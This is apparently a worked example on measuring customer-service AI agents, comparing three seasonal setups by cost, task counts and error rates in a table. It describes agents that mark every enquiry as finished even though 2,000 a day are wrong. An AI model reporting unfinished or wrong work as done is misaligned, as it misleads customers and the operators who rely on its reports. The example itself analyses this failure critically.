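In spring, the firm gives each shop one agent. The agents take on 8,000 enquiries, mark them all as finished and get 2,000 wrong. In summer, the firm replaces each agent with five specialists, for orders, deliveries, returns, invoices and complaints. They handle the same enquiries just as well as before, but each enquiry generates two and a half tasks on average. In autumn, the firm goes back to one agent per shop and tells it to pass on anything it isn't sure about. Each enquiry an agent gets wrong costs RMB 8 to put right, because the customer is annoyed and somebody has to find out what the agent promised.

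| Per day | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active agents | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| Tasks marked as finished | 8,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Enquiries settled to the customer's satisfaction | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,700 |
| Enquiries the agents got wrong | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Cost of running the agents | RMB 4,000 | RMB 8,000 | RMB 5,000 |
| Cost of correcting their mistakes | RMB 16,000 | RMB 16,000 | RMB 2,400 |
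| **Cost per accepted result** | **RMB 3.33** | **RMB 4.00** | **RMB 1.30** |
| Enquiries passed straight to staff | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of those enquiries | RMB 12,000 | RMB 12,000 | RMB 24,000 |
| **Cost of all 10,000 enquiries** | **RMB 32,000** | **RMB 36,000** | **RMB 31,400** |

Both DAA and the task count make summer look like a great success. There are five times as many agents and two and a half times as many tasks, but customers are no better off and the firm pays RMB 4,000 more a day. A manager whose bonus depended on DAA would still keep the summer arrangement.

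The number of accepted results correctly shows no improvement in summer, but it makes autumn look slightly worse than spring. Cost per accepted result makes autumn look too good. It falls by 61% from spring to autumn, largely because the agents have stopped attempting the hard enquiries, while the firm's total bill falls by only 2%.

The firm should still prefer autumn, mostly because only 300 people a day got a wrong answer from an agent that had marked their problem as solved, compared with 2,000 a day in spring. None of the four measures shows this number directly.
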